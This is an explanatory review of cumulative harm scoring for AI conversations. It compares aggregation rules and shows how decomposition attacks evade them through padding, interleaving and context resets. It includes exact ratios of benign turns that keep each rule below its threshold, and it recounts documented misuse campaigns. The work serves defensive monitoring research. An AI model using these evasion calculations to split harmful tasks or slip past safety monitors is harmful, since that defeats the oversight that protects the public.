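# Cumulative harm scoring of AI conversations under dilution, interleaving and context resets

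## What a cumulative harm score is and how it can be evaded

A cumulative harm score is a number that a service running a language model computes from many messages to estimate whether the person sending them is working towards something harmful. Such services already screen their traffic with classifiers, which are programs (often small language models) that rate how dangerous a piece of text looks. Most of these ratings cover one message, or one message and its reply, and the conversation continues as long as no single rating is too high. A cumulative scorer keeps the ratings or the messages and scores them together. It can cover one conversation, everything from one account, or a group of similar requests from many accounts.

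The case for cumulative scoring rests on the decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers elsewhere. Honest people send the same requests. A server's administrator and somebody planning to break in may use identical words to ask how it checks passwords. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that no improvement in classifying the current request can remove this ambiguity.

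Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much harder the fragments are to recognise. They generated biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, split them into parts, and gave the parts to Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier. For comparison, they also gave it parts of questions that models answer freely. The classifier ranked a harmful fragment above a harmless one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model into answering the whole question, the figure was 71%. Training the classifier on examples of these attacks raised the two figures to 76% and 89%, but fragments remained harder to recognise than jailbreaks. The models' own refusals were also less effective against fragments. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly and 48% of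 the fragments.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the failure formally. Let g be a score computed from one turn alone, with a limit τ, and let G be a score computed from a turn and everything before it, with a limit θ. A conversation meets the definition if it is harmful, if g stays below τ on every turn, and if some G reaches θ at some turn. A function that flagged every conversation would satisfy the last condition trivially, so G must also stay below θ on harmless conversations, which is most of the difficulty of building a scorer. The mechanisms the paper lists include splitting a task, wearing down a model's refusals over many turns, and gathering innocuous facts about a person until they add up to a profile.

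### An invented record

Some made-up numbers help to fix ideas. Suppose a user needs four answers to complete a harmful project. The classifier gives each of the four requests a turn score of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives everything else the user writes 0.05. The service refuses any turn that scores 0.7 or more. A stretch of the record might read:

0.05, 0.6, 0.05, 0.6, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.6

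The highest score is 0.6, so every turn passes and the user gets all four answers. The service compares each score with the limit separately and then discards it, so neither the order of the turns nor the number of benign turns affects the result.

Lowering the limit to 0.6 would stop this user, but it would also block every honest person who asked any one of the four questions. Sun and colleagues use the term "matched control" for a benign request that seeks the same capability as a request in an attack. Almost any scorer can let recipe questions through. Matched controls are the hard test because, in a single message, the administrator asking about passwords looks exactly like the intruder.

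### The parts of a scorer

Every cumulative scorer starts from a turn score or an equivalent. The score can come from a language model that reads the message or from a much cruder method. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) deals with proxies, programs that sit between an application and the model and have to decide without the delay and expense of calling a second model. Its turn score is the sum of the weights of the suspicious phrases that the message matches.

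An aggregation rule combines many turn scores, or the turns themselves, into one judgement. *SafeDream* (2026) gives the usual rationale for using a running sum to separate attacks from benign conversations: any single turn's risk score is weak and noisy, but an attack persistently pushes the scores up, while in a benign conversation they only fluctuate. Corll also argues that evidence should be accumulated rather than averaged. Instead of a formula, the rule can use a language model to read the collected messages and judge what they seem to be for.

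The rule can only use what the service has kept, so memory is a separate design choice. The service may keep the whole record, only the most recent turns, or only the most suspicious ones. Its designers also choose the unit of accumulation, the span over which the service adds up evidence, which may be a conversation, an account, a cluster of similar requests or all traffic. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters, so that requests from different accounts can count towards the same total.

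Finally, the service sets a threshold and responds when the aggregate crosses it. The obvious response is blocking, but Mishra and colleagues also list a warning, added friction, a log entry for later audit, and a switch to a stricter policy for the rest of the session. Using one of these by mistake does much less harm than blocking by mistake, so a service that uses them can set a lower threshold.

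The table sets out how five published designs fill these places.

| Design | What it scores | How it aggregates | Unit of accumulation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | Suspicious phrases in each turn | Highest turn score, plus additions for persistence and variety | Conversation | Block at 0.7 |
| *SafeDream* | Risk of each turn | Running sum that cannot fall below zero | Conversation | Closer analysis, then an alarm |
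| Mishra and colleagues | Topic drift, accumulated sensitive detail, growing compliance | Weighted sum or a small trained network | Conversation | Warning, friction, logging or stricter policy |
| Brown and colleagues (2025) | Harmfulness of each prompt | A language model reads up to 30 of the highest-scoring prompts | Account | Deny further requests |
| Brown and colleagues (2026) | Suspiciousness of each request | Sum of the highest scores, then review by a language model | Cluster across accounts | Allow or refuse |

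### Three ways to keep the total low

A user who knows that the service adds up evidence has three broad options, and each works against a different part of the scorer.

Padding means adding benign turns to lower the aggregate score, and the resulting drop is called dilution. Benign turns may count against suspicious ones in the formula, or they may fill a limited memory until older turns drop out. Both effects appear in published tests. Corll's scorer missed 54 attacks, 15 of which were conversations whose benign opening turns had lowered the score. In the 2025 experiments of Brown and colleagues, precision (the share of flagged users who really were attackers) fell for every classifier as benign queries took up more of the attackers' histories. Keeping the most suspicious prompts made the drop smaller but did not prevent it.

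Interleaving means mixing unrelated topics into the record so that the common purpose of the relevant turns is harder to infer. The same benign message can serve as both padding and interleaving, but the two work differently. Padding lowers the score, whereas interleaving misleads whatever judges the purpose of the turns, so it can succeed even when every suspicious message is still in memory at full weight. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging for defenders. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* describes a lightweight, carefully prompted monitor that judges the accumulated record at each new request. It stopped 93% of attacks, and the paper reports that it remained robust when attackers injected large numbers of random tasks. However, that monitor could see the whole sequence.

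A context reset removes that advantage because the user continues the work in a fresh session or account, whose record starts empty. Improving the aggregation rule doesn't help, since scores accumulate only within one session or account and the rule never receives the earlier turns. If the user in the invented record asked the four questions from four accounts, a scorer that worked per account would have four records, each with a single 0.6. For a 2026 study, Brown and colleagues built an automated attack of this general kind and ran it against a monitor that reads one context at a time. At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught practically every decomposition attack that stayed within one context, but only about 20% of those spread over several.

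Resets do have drawbacks for the attacker. The 2025 paper points out that new accounts need payment details and perhaps identity checks, and that creating many accounts in a short time may itself look odd. How much this deters attackers depends on the service.

None of the three behaviours is suspicious in itself. Ordinary users switch between topics, ask one awkward question in a long and otherwise routine session, and open a new chat when the old one gets slow. A scorer that treated long, mixed or frequently restarted histories as evidence of evasion would mostly flag these users.

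### What each side sees and controls

Claims about a scorer's robustness mean little without the assumptions behind them, and published work differs a good deal on what the attacker can do. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), the attacker writes the user's side of one conversation and chooses each message based on the replies so far. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) adds that the attacker may suspect a detector is present but does not know its threshold. The paper claims no robustness against an attacker who optimises directly against the score.

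Sun and colleagues give the attacker much more access. Their attacker chooses the wording, order and padding of the requests, decides which identity sends each one, sees whether the service allowed or blocked it, and can try again after a refusal. In their results, protection that holds against a single attempt can disappear once the attacker can learn from refusals. The six people who tested the 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues for two months had the most access, because they could see its suspiciousness scores and cluster assignments while they worked.

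The sensible default for anyone building a scorer is close to Sun and colleagues' version. Users of a public service control their wording, order, timing and, within limits, their identities, and they can always tell a refusal from an answer. They normally can't see the score or the threshold, but relying on that secrecy would be unwise because they can work out roughly where the threshold is through repeated attempts.

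In the model of Sun and colleagues, the defending service can see every current and past request, along with account, timing and routing data, but not who combines the answers. From this data it forms linkable groups, which are sets of requests that it can tell belong together, for example because they share an account. Sun and colleagues call a party that can pool all its answers an access coalition. Linkable groups need not match access coalitions, because one coalition may use many accounts and several people may share an account.

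Many designs also require a decision before the model replies. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* argues for this because the user may already have read or copied a harmful answer by the time a later check flags it. However, the scorer then can't use any evidence that only the reply would reveal.

Three rates describe how well a scorer does under such assumptions. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain everything they need. A scorer can flag an attack that still succeeds. In the invented record, an alarm after the fourth answer would count towards recall but prevent nothing, while refusing just one of the four requests would defeat the attack. The false positive rate is the share of benign turns, conversations or accounts that the scorer flags, and it can't be interpreted unless the unit is stated. Corll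 reports 90.8% recall with false alarms on 1.20% of benign conversations. If those alarms were independent, a person who held 100 benign conversations would have about a 70% chance of triggering at least one.

### Documented cases

Attacks of this kind have been used against real targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software divided intrusions into technical tasks for Claude, Anthropic's model, and each task appeared legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the attack and combined results across sessions. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days.

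Brown and colleagues cite this as a case in which Anthropic found the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. But Anthropic's own report attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack and does not explain how investigators connected the sessions. They must have joined some evidence to map the operation and its accounts, but the report is weak support for any particular method.

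Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) confirms that mixing happens at scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this covertly, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made detection harder. A typical prompt looked benign on its own, and the pattern emerged only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

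Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an example of resets. After the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in that campaign between May and July.

All these cases were reported by one company, which has a commercial interest in the distillation cases. They include only activity that somebody noticed, so we cannot tell from them how often such tactics succeed. In these cases, accounts did not reliably correspond to individual people. In one case from the September report, an intruder used stolen access keys, so the harmful requests blended in with those of the keys' legitimate owner. In another, a reseller used a single account to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant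 application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A per-account score would have combined all the customers' requests.

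## Choosing a scoring rule: how averages and decay let evidence fade

Simple aggregation rules are fast, and a reviewer can check them by hand and calculate exactly how much padding each one can take before it fails. The examples here reuse the invented user, whose four necessary questions score 0.6 each and whose other messages score 0.05. Most of the limits are also invented, and four suspicious turns in a row are enough to trigger each rule.

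### Averages

The plain average is the sum of the turn scores divided by the number of turns. If the service raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5, four suspicious turns averaging 0.60 trigger it. With one benign turn added at the start, the average falls to 2.45 / 5 = 0.49 and there is no alarm. On the invented record, where half the turns are benign, the running average never rises above 0.38.

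How much padding a user needs depends on where the limit lies between the two kinds of score. If suspicious turns score s, benign turns score b and the limit is L, the average stays below the limit once there are more than

(s − L) / (L − b)

benign turns for each suspicious one. Here that is 0.1 / 0.45, or two benign turns for every nine suspicious ones. A limit of 0.1 would raise the figure to ten benign turns for each suspicious one, but it would also catch anyone who asked a single awkward question in the first 11 turns of a conversation. No choice of limit separates these cases, because one suspicious turn in 11 and ten in 110 give the same average. The average measures how concentrated the evidence is and ignores how much of it there is.

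Giving recent turns more weight doesn't help. Corll considers an average in which the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, and proves that it has a ceiling. If every turn has the same score s, the weighted average is

(w₁s + w₂s + … + wₙs) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = s,

however long the conversation lasts. More generally, no weighted average can exceed the highest score that goes into it. With a limit of 0.7, the invented user could ask suspicious questions all day and the average would stay at 0.6. Corll also tried the formula on nine handwritten attacks. Five of them had a suspicious phrase in every user turn and still scored only 0.3 to 0.5.

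A service that averages scores therefore has to set its limit below the scores of the turns it wants to catch, so a single such turn at the start of a conversation crosses the limit. The service can wait for a minimum number of turns before it acts, but then it doesn't check the first few questions.

### Sums that decay

Summing the scores instead of averaging them removes the ceiling. With a running sum and a limit of 1.5, the invented record sets off the alarm at its fifth turn, the third suspicious question. Padding can't prevent this, because benign turns never lower the sum. But thirty benign turns at 0.05 each also add up to 1.5, so every long conversation eventually sets off the alarm.

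This is why designers add decay. A decaying sum keeps a fixed fraction of the old total at each turn, for example

S = 0.8 × S + s.

Over a long run of benign turns, the sum now settles at 0.25. Four consecutive suspicious turns, starting from an empty record, bring it to 0.60, 1.08, 1.46 and 1.77, so the fourth triggers the alarm. But with two benign turns between consecutive suspicious ones, the sum never gets above about 1.38, however long the user continues. (The peak settles at the value x where x = 0.512x + 0.672, which gives 1.377.) The invented record peaks at 1.44 and also triggers no alarm.

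A user who needs only four answers can avoid the alarm with less padding than this. With one benign turn between consecutive questions, the fourth question brings the sum to 1.47. The fifth would set off the alarm, but the user doesn't need to ask it. Tests of a decaying rule should therefore consider how many answers a project needs, as well as whether the rule would eventually detect it.

Slower decay forces a user to add more padding. If the sum keeps 0.9 of its value at each turn, the user needs seven benign turns between one harmful turn and the next to stay below 1.5 indefinitely. However, the benign background also rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so two awkward questions in a row after a long ordinary session trigger an alarm, compared with three under the faster decay.

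Mishra and colleagues suggest instead requiring sustained low risk before the score clears. If the sum started to fade only at the fifth benign turn in a row, two benign turns between questions would gain the user nothing, and the third question would bring the sum to 2.0. Honest users' awkward questions would also count against them for longer. A service could also let the sum fade with elapsed time. Padding the conversation with extra turns would then be useless, but a patient user could wait, and a busy honest user might send 30 messages before the sum had faded much.

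### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, deals with the growing benign total by subtracting a baseline from every score. It also never lets the total fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for continuous inspection. With a baseline of 0.2, the rule is

G = max(0, G + s − 0.2).

Each suspicious turn adds 0.4 to the score G, and each benign turn subtracts 0.15. With a limit of 1.0, three suspicious turns in a row trigger the alarm, because G reaches 1.2. In the invented record, the alarm comes on the fifth turn, when G is 1.05 and the user does not yet have the fourth answer. Neither the average nor the decaying sum triggered an alarm by then.

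Because the score has a floor at zero, a benign opening has no effect, and benign turns help the user only when they come between suspicious ones. Without the floor, a user could open with a hundred benign turns, lower the score to −15, and so offset later suspicious turns.

Those turns still help, though. The break-even point follows the same formula as for the average, but with the baseline in place of the limit, which gives 0.4 / 0.15, or about 2.7 benign turns per suspicious one. With three benign turns between suspicious ones, G returns to zero every time and never exceeds 0.4. With two, it rises by 0.1 per suspicious question and reaches the limit only at the seventh, too late to stop a project that needs four answers.

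Lowering the baseline to 0.1 would raise the break-even point to ten benign turns. It would also set off the alarm for anyone who asked two such questions in a row, or three within 13 turns. A higher limit would set off the alarm for fewer of these people, but the alarm would also come later.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the same rule inside a single prompt, adding up how uncertain a language model is about each successive word fragment. In one of its examples, an average over successive windows never crosses its threshold, while the CUSUM does. The last point where the total was zero also gives an estimate of where the change began, so a reviewer knows which turns to read first.

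*SafeDream* justifies its use of CUSUM with a theorem that no other rule detects a change faster at a given false alarm rate. The theorem applies to a process that changes once and stays changed, so it doesn't cover a user who pads the conversation by repeatedly returning to harmless topics.

### Log-odds and the very benign turn

*SafeDream* does not add up the raw scores. It first converts each score r to log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), which are zero for a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. There is a good reason for this. If every score were an accurate probability and every turn an independent piece of evidence, adding log-odds would be roughly the right way to combine them. The rule is then

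G = max(0, G + Λ − κ),

where Λ is the log-odds of the current turn and κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations.

Log-odds, however, have no lower bound. *SafeDream* treats any score below 10⁻⁶ as 10⁻⁶, but a turn at this floor still has log-odds of about −13.8 and changes the total by −13.8 − κ. If κ is the log-odds of 0.05, about −2.9, a suspicious turn at 0.6 adds 3.35 and a turn at the floor subtracts 10.9. With an alarm limit of 12, four suspicious turns in a row trigger the alarm, but a single floor turn after the third erases the accumulated total. A user could therefore avoid the alarm with one very benign turn for every three suspicious ones, whereas the CUSUM on raw scores required three benign turns for every suspicious one.

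This seems the wrong way to treat the evidence. A classifier may label a recipe question harmless with high confidence, but that label gives very little evidence about why the same person asked about passwords.

It is unclear how much the problem affects *SafeDream* itself, because the published experiments do not vary the amount of padding. *SafeDream*'s turn score comes from the internal state of a language model that has read the conversation so far, so a harmless message late in an attack may still score well above the floor. The experiments do show that the running sum mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, the false positive rate on benign conversations rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but recall also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%, and the alarms came earlier.

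The obvious remedy is to cap how much a benign turn can subtract, most simply by raising the floor, say from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01. A turn scored at the floor then subtracts only 1.65 in the example, so a user needs slightly more than two such turns to offset each suspicious one.

The new floor makes false alarms more likely for honest users. Suppose an honest user alternates between awkward questions and plainly harmless ones. Under the old floor, every harmless turn reset the total to zero. Under the new one, the total rises by about 1.7 with each further awkward question, and the seventh sets off the alarm.

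A cap can also make the scores of benign conversations drift upward. Because κ is an average, the increases and decreases in a benign conversation should cancel out, but the cap shrinks only the decreases. If nine benign turns in ten add 1 and the tenth subtracts 9, but the cap reduces that subtraction to 1, the score rises by an average of 0.8 per turn and reaches the limit of 12 after about 15 turns. The service can stop the drift by recalculating κ from the capped scores, but each suspicious turn then adds less too.

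Earlier spam filters and intrusion detectors had the same problem. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested two filters that add up a weight for every word in an email. In one of them the weights are log-odds, so words typical of legitimate mail subtract from the score. Adding 150 or fewer such words got half of the blocked spam past either filter, and 30 were enough for a sender who could try out test messages. Keeping the more vulnerable filter's weights small, which works much like a cap, meant that senders needed 60% to 100% more words. Retraining on padded spam restored both filters to about their original performance, though this may work less well for conversations, where the padding can be any ordinary question. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied a detector that counts unusual sequences among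 the last 128 requests a program makes to its operating system. It showed that harmless filler requests could keep the count at zero during an intrusion, so no limit on the count would have caught it.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's own answer to the ceiling is to start from the highest turn score and add to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses

The match ratio is the share of turns that contain any suspicious phrase, and the categories are the different kinds of phrase that appear. The proxy adds 0.2 if the scores rise steadily over the last three or more turns, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the result at 1 and blocks the request at 0.7.

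Persistence now raises the score. Four turns at 0.5, all of one kind, average 0.5 but score 0.95 under this formula. Padding can't lower the peak, but the match ratio is an average of ones and zeros, so benign turns dilute it. Four turns at 0.3 score 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, and the proxy blocks them. One added benign turn lowers the ratio to 4/5 and the score to 0.66, and the proxy lets the request through.

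Weaker evidence takes less padding to dilute. If the suspicious turns score 0.6, the user needs more than 3.5 benign turns for each of them. At 0.5 the user needs more than 1.25, and at 0.3 more than one benign turn for every eight suspicious ones. This is a problem for a defence against decomposition attacks, which are designed so that every turn scores low.

The formula needs a cut-off before it fits the invented record, because it counts every turn with a score above zero as a match and the record's benign messages score 0.05. A language-model classifier that never returns exactly zero would give every conversation a match ratio of 1, so a service using the formula would have to choose a cut-off. If the benign turns count as zero, the proxy blocks the invented user at the second turn, on the first suspicious question, with a score of 0.825. It would also block an honest administrator who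 asked the same question at that point. Any single question scoring 0.6 is enough to trigger a block if it comes within the first four turns.

Corll measured 90.8% recall on 588 attacks and a 1.20% false positive rate on 10,066 benign conversations, nearly all of them real. Only 100 of the attacks were built with benign openings, and 15 of those were missed. The other 39 missed attacks used only one kind of low-weight phrase, and not in every turn. The false positives came mostly from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do.

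The recall figure probably reflects the test set more than real attackers. Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from phrases in a collection of single prompts, because no public set of multi-turn prompt injections existed. The scores of these attacks cluster artificially, in a way that real attacks' scores are unlikely to. When Corll raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%. Two kinds of phrase have a weight of 0.3, and 0.3 + 0.4 is exactly the limit, so a whole group of attacks reached it at once.

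Recall was 0% on two further collections, whose attacks use innocuous language. Corll reasonably excludes them from the totals because phrase matching cannot detect such attacks, but decomposition attacks look much more like these collections than like the main test set. An aggregation rule cannot detect an attack if the turn scores contain no evidence of it.

The table compares the rules on the invented scores. The third column shows how many benign turns per suspicious turn keep the score below a rule's limit indefinitely. For the average and Corll's rule, the benign turns have to come first.

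| Rule | Invented record | Benign turns needed per suspicious turn | Honest behaviour that sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, limit 0.5 | Passes, peak 0.38 | 1 for every 4 | One suspicious question as the opening message |
| Sum without decay, limit 1.5 | Alarm at turn 5 | No number is enough | 30 ordinary turns |
| Decaying sum, limit 1.5 | Passes, peak 1.44 | 2 | Three suspicious questions in a row after a long benign session |
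| CUSUM on raw scores, limit 1.0 | Alarm at turn 5 | 3 | Three suspicious questions in a row |
| Corll's rule, limit 0.7, benign turns scored 0 | Block at turn 2 | 4 | One suspicious question in the first four turns |

### Weighing the present against the past

None of these rules looks at the current message before deciding how much the past should count. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, propose one that does. A language model rates the current message R on a scale from 1 to 5. Two further judgements concern the past: whether the conversation up to the previous turn looks malicious, and whether the previous reply might help somebody do harm. The system combines these into a single number, here called H, and computes

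F = R + (1 − (R − 1) / 4) × H.

The past therefore counts in full when the current message looks harmless, and not at all when the message already has the highest rating. For example, if H is 2 (an invented value), a message rated 1 gets a total of 3, and one rated 3 gets a total of 4. The system refuses above 3.5 and answers under extra safety constraints between 2 and 3.5, so it refuses the second message only because of what came before it.

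A benign message can't displace earlier evidence in this formula the way it can in an average. But it can make the next judgement of the conversation more lenient, depending on how well a language model reads a long, mixed record.

After its first refusal, the system refuses everything else in the conversation, so later padding can't undo the refusal. This rule seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues removed it in one test, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2%.

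But a single false alarm also ends an honest user's conversation. On a standard test of excessive caution, the defence raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 9.6% to 12.4% with one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% with another. The test consists of single prompts, so it doesn't measure how many long conversations the defence would cut off. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too conservative for a general-purpose service.

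The exact weighting made little difference in tests by Ma and colleagues. They tried counting earlier turns in full, at half weight, and more heavily when the current message looked worse, and every version kept the attack success rate below 2%. This is weak evidence that the choice is unimportant, though. In another of their tests, with attacks of up to seven turns, the system caught nearly all of them within the first three turns, when there was little history to weigh. Ma and colleagues name attacks spread over much longer conversations as a likely weakness.

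### How much dilution costs in tests

In the arithmetic so far, the turn scores stay the same and only the total changes. Dilution can also happen inside the classifier, if the service gives it several turns at once. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* studies a detector that measures how closely a text's effect inside a language model resembles that of known unsafe requests. The paper compares human-written attacks with real benign conversations. When the detector scored each user turn alone and kept the highest score, it ranked an attack above a benign conversation 81% of the time, compared with 74% when it scored the whole history as one text. For conversations with seven or more user turns, the figures were 86% and 74%.

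Short excerpts are not always better. On a second model they did worse, although both methods were close to guessing, at 56% and 59%. Keeping the highest score helps only if some turn stands out. Against automated attacks that approached their goal gradually, single-turn scoring did no better than guessing, and scoring the whole history usually ranked the attack below the benign conversation.

In the same experiments, with three-turn excerpts, a limit that flagged 9% of synthetic benign conversations flagged 91% of real ones. A service that uses CUSUM should therefore estimate its baseline from its own traffic rather than invent one or take it from synthetic conversations.

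Mishra and colleagues tested padding by generating attacks in which long benign turns surround one harmful request, and pairing them with similar conversations that lacked the request. Their weighted sum of topic drift, sensitive detail and growing compliance ranked the attack above the benign conversation only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On attacks that split a task into fragments, the same sum scored 94%. The padding was designed to suppress the drift signal, and the sum could not adjust because its weights were fixed. Even so, ranking conversations by the highest drift value from any turn, without the other two signals, scored 79%.

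Two safety models that read the whole transcript ranked all the padded attacks correctly, but these conversations came from templates. One of the models fell to 70% when Mishra and colleagues tried it on attacks written by people.

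## Keeping the most suspicious evidence, and what long histories cost

The highest drift value held up better against padding than the weighted sum did because an extra turn can never lower a maximum. Other rules share this property because they count only the worst-looking turns in a history, so adding benign turns doesn't dilute the score. But honest users also produce a few bad-looking turns, and a scorer finds more of them in longer histories.

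### The maximum and the sum of the k highest scores

The simplest such rule keeps the highest turn score so far and raises an alarm when that score reaches the limit. It suits streaming classifiers, which check a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one trained partly on the highest score so far, because a service that has cut off a reply can't undo that decision. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) test an equivalent monitor that raises an alarm the first time any step crosses a single fixed limit.

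A maximum does not accumulate, though. In the invented record, it is 0.6 after the first of the four suspicious questions and still 0.6 after the fourth.

Adding up only the k highest scores fixes this. With k = 4 and a limit of 2.0, the invented record reaches 1.85 at the third question and 2.4 at the fourth. If the service scores each request before the model replies, it can refuse to answer the fourth question. A thousand benign turns between the questions would make no difference. Ordinary turns scoring 0.05 each can add at most 0.2, however long the conversation lasts, because only four can count. The plain sum set off an alarm after 30 of them.

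With k = 1 the rule takes the highest score, and with k as large as the history it adds up every score. With k = 4, a user could ask forty questions scoring 0.45 each and the total would stop at 1.8, because only four scores count. A larger k would count more of this weak evidence, but it would also count more of the benign background, and twenty ordinary turns at 0.05 each add up to 1.0.

### Rolling windows and buffers

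If a language model judges the prompts themselves, the service has to decide which ones to show it. Many designs use a rolling window, which holds only the latest part of the record. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* keeps the most recent 24 turns. These seem to include the assistant's replies, so the window covers about 12 exchanges.

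Padding weakens a window more than an average, because benign turns eventually push earlier evidence out of the window, however high it scored. If the window holds 30 prompts, 29 benign prompts between consecutive questions are enough to keep any two questions from appearing in it together.

A buffer instead holds the m highest-scoring prompts from the whole history. A new prompt enters only if it scores higher than the lowest one already there, so plainly harmless prompts don't displace more suspicious ones. The compute-intensive model needs to read the buffer again only when its contents change. If scores arrive in random order, the nth prompt enters a buffer of 30 with probability 30/n, so the contents change only about 77 times on average between the 31st prompt and the 400th.

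This protection is weaker than what summing the k highest scores gives. No benign turn can lower that sum, but a benign prompt with a high enough score can push a harmful one out of the buffer, which may make the model's judgement more lenient.

### Testing a buffer on simulated users

In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested a buffer with their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. For the benchmark, they selected 50 biology questions that several strong, compliant models answered the same way, that a well-guarded Claude model refused, and that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. An attacker therefore needs help from a strong model, but that model will not answer the question when it is asked whole.

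The task was to tell attackers from honest users. Each simulated user had between 10 and 400 past queries. Honest users' queries were all benign, while each attacker query had a fixed chance of being harmful. A version of Llama Guard trained on examples of the attacks scored every query, and the buffer kept the 30 with the highest scores, or all of them if there were fewer than 30. A second model then read the buffered queries in order from most to least suspicious, looked for patterns of misuse and labelled the user.

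The rolling window was the baseline. It worked well when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful and failed when benign prompts filled it. Brown and colleagues assumed that the reading model could read about 30 prompts of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Some current models accept a million tokens, so a service could now give all 400 prompts to one model, but it would have to pay for that reading repeatedly.

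The paper measures the buffer's benefit as a gain in area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random benign one. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the tuned Llama Guard as the reader, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The paper attributes the larger gain to stronger models' ability to learn from their input, which seems plausible because finding a pattern across 30 prompts is a different task from rating a single prompt.

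But the starting figures describe single prompts and the final ones describe users, so the improvement combines the effect of reading many prompts with the effect of choosing the worst ones. The AUC figures don't show how much each contributes.

The experiment also varied the harmful share of attackers' prompts, from one in ten to one in 4,000. The table shows precision (the share of flags that were correct) when the limit was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

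| Harmful share of prompts | Precision, one prompt at a time | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that the buffer dramatically outperforms single-prompt scoring, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Padding lowers precision for single prompts because it makes harmful prompts rarer, but precision for users depends on the share of users who are attackers, which padding doesn't change. The buffer's precision also hardly changed when the limit was set to catch 99% instead of 90%, a pattern that a detector would also produce if it flagged nearly everybody.

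Even on the favourable reading, more than four in five flags were wrong. The paper labels this share "FPR", but it is one minus precision, not the share of honest users flagged. The paper also reports that heavy padding could still significantly increase false positives for every classifier.

The likely reason is that the buffer fills with the worst-looking benign prompts. Suppose an attacker has sent 400 prompts, of which four are harmful. An AUC of 0.76 for single prompts means that, on average, 24% of benign prompts outrank a harmful one, or about 95 of the 396. The buffer holds only 30 prompts, so some harmful ones will score high enough to get in, but many won't. An honest user's buffer also contains the 30 most alarming of 400 prompts, so the reader has to compare two alarming lists that may differ by one or two entries.

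The benign prompts in this test seem to have been fragments of biology questions on sensitive subjects, which makes the test harder than ordinary traffic would be. Recipe questions, for example, would score much lower and stay out of the buffer. But the difficulty is about right for testing whether a system can tell an attacker from an honest biologist.

An AUC of 0.86 is also little help in predicting how the buffer would perform at a false alarm rate that a service could accept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on AI agents in which strong ranking did not produce useful first alerts at low false alarm rates. A service that denies all further requests to the people it flags needs to know how many attackers it would catch while flagging, say, one honest user in a thousand.

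### How false alarms grow with the length of a history

Suppose 2% of benign turns score 0.6 or more, independently, and the service raises an alarm at the fifth such turn. The number of high scores an honest user has after n turns then follows a binomial distribution with mean 0.02n. After 50 turns, the user has one high score on average and very rarely five. After 400 turns, the average is eight.

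| Turns in the history | Honest users with at least five high scores | Limit that keeps the share below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3% | 5 |
| 100 | 5% | 7 |
| 200 | 37% | 11 |
| 400 | 90% | 17 |

The users are the same in the first row as in the last. Because the rule never reduces old scores, it eventually flags everyone who keeps using the service. Letting old scores decay would prevent this, but it would also make padding effective again.

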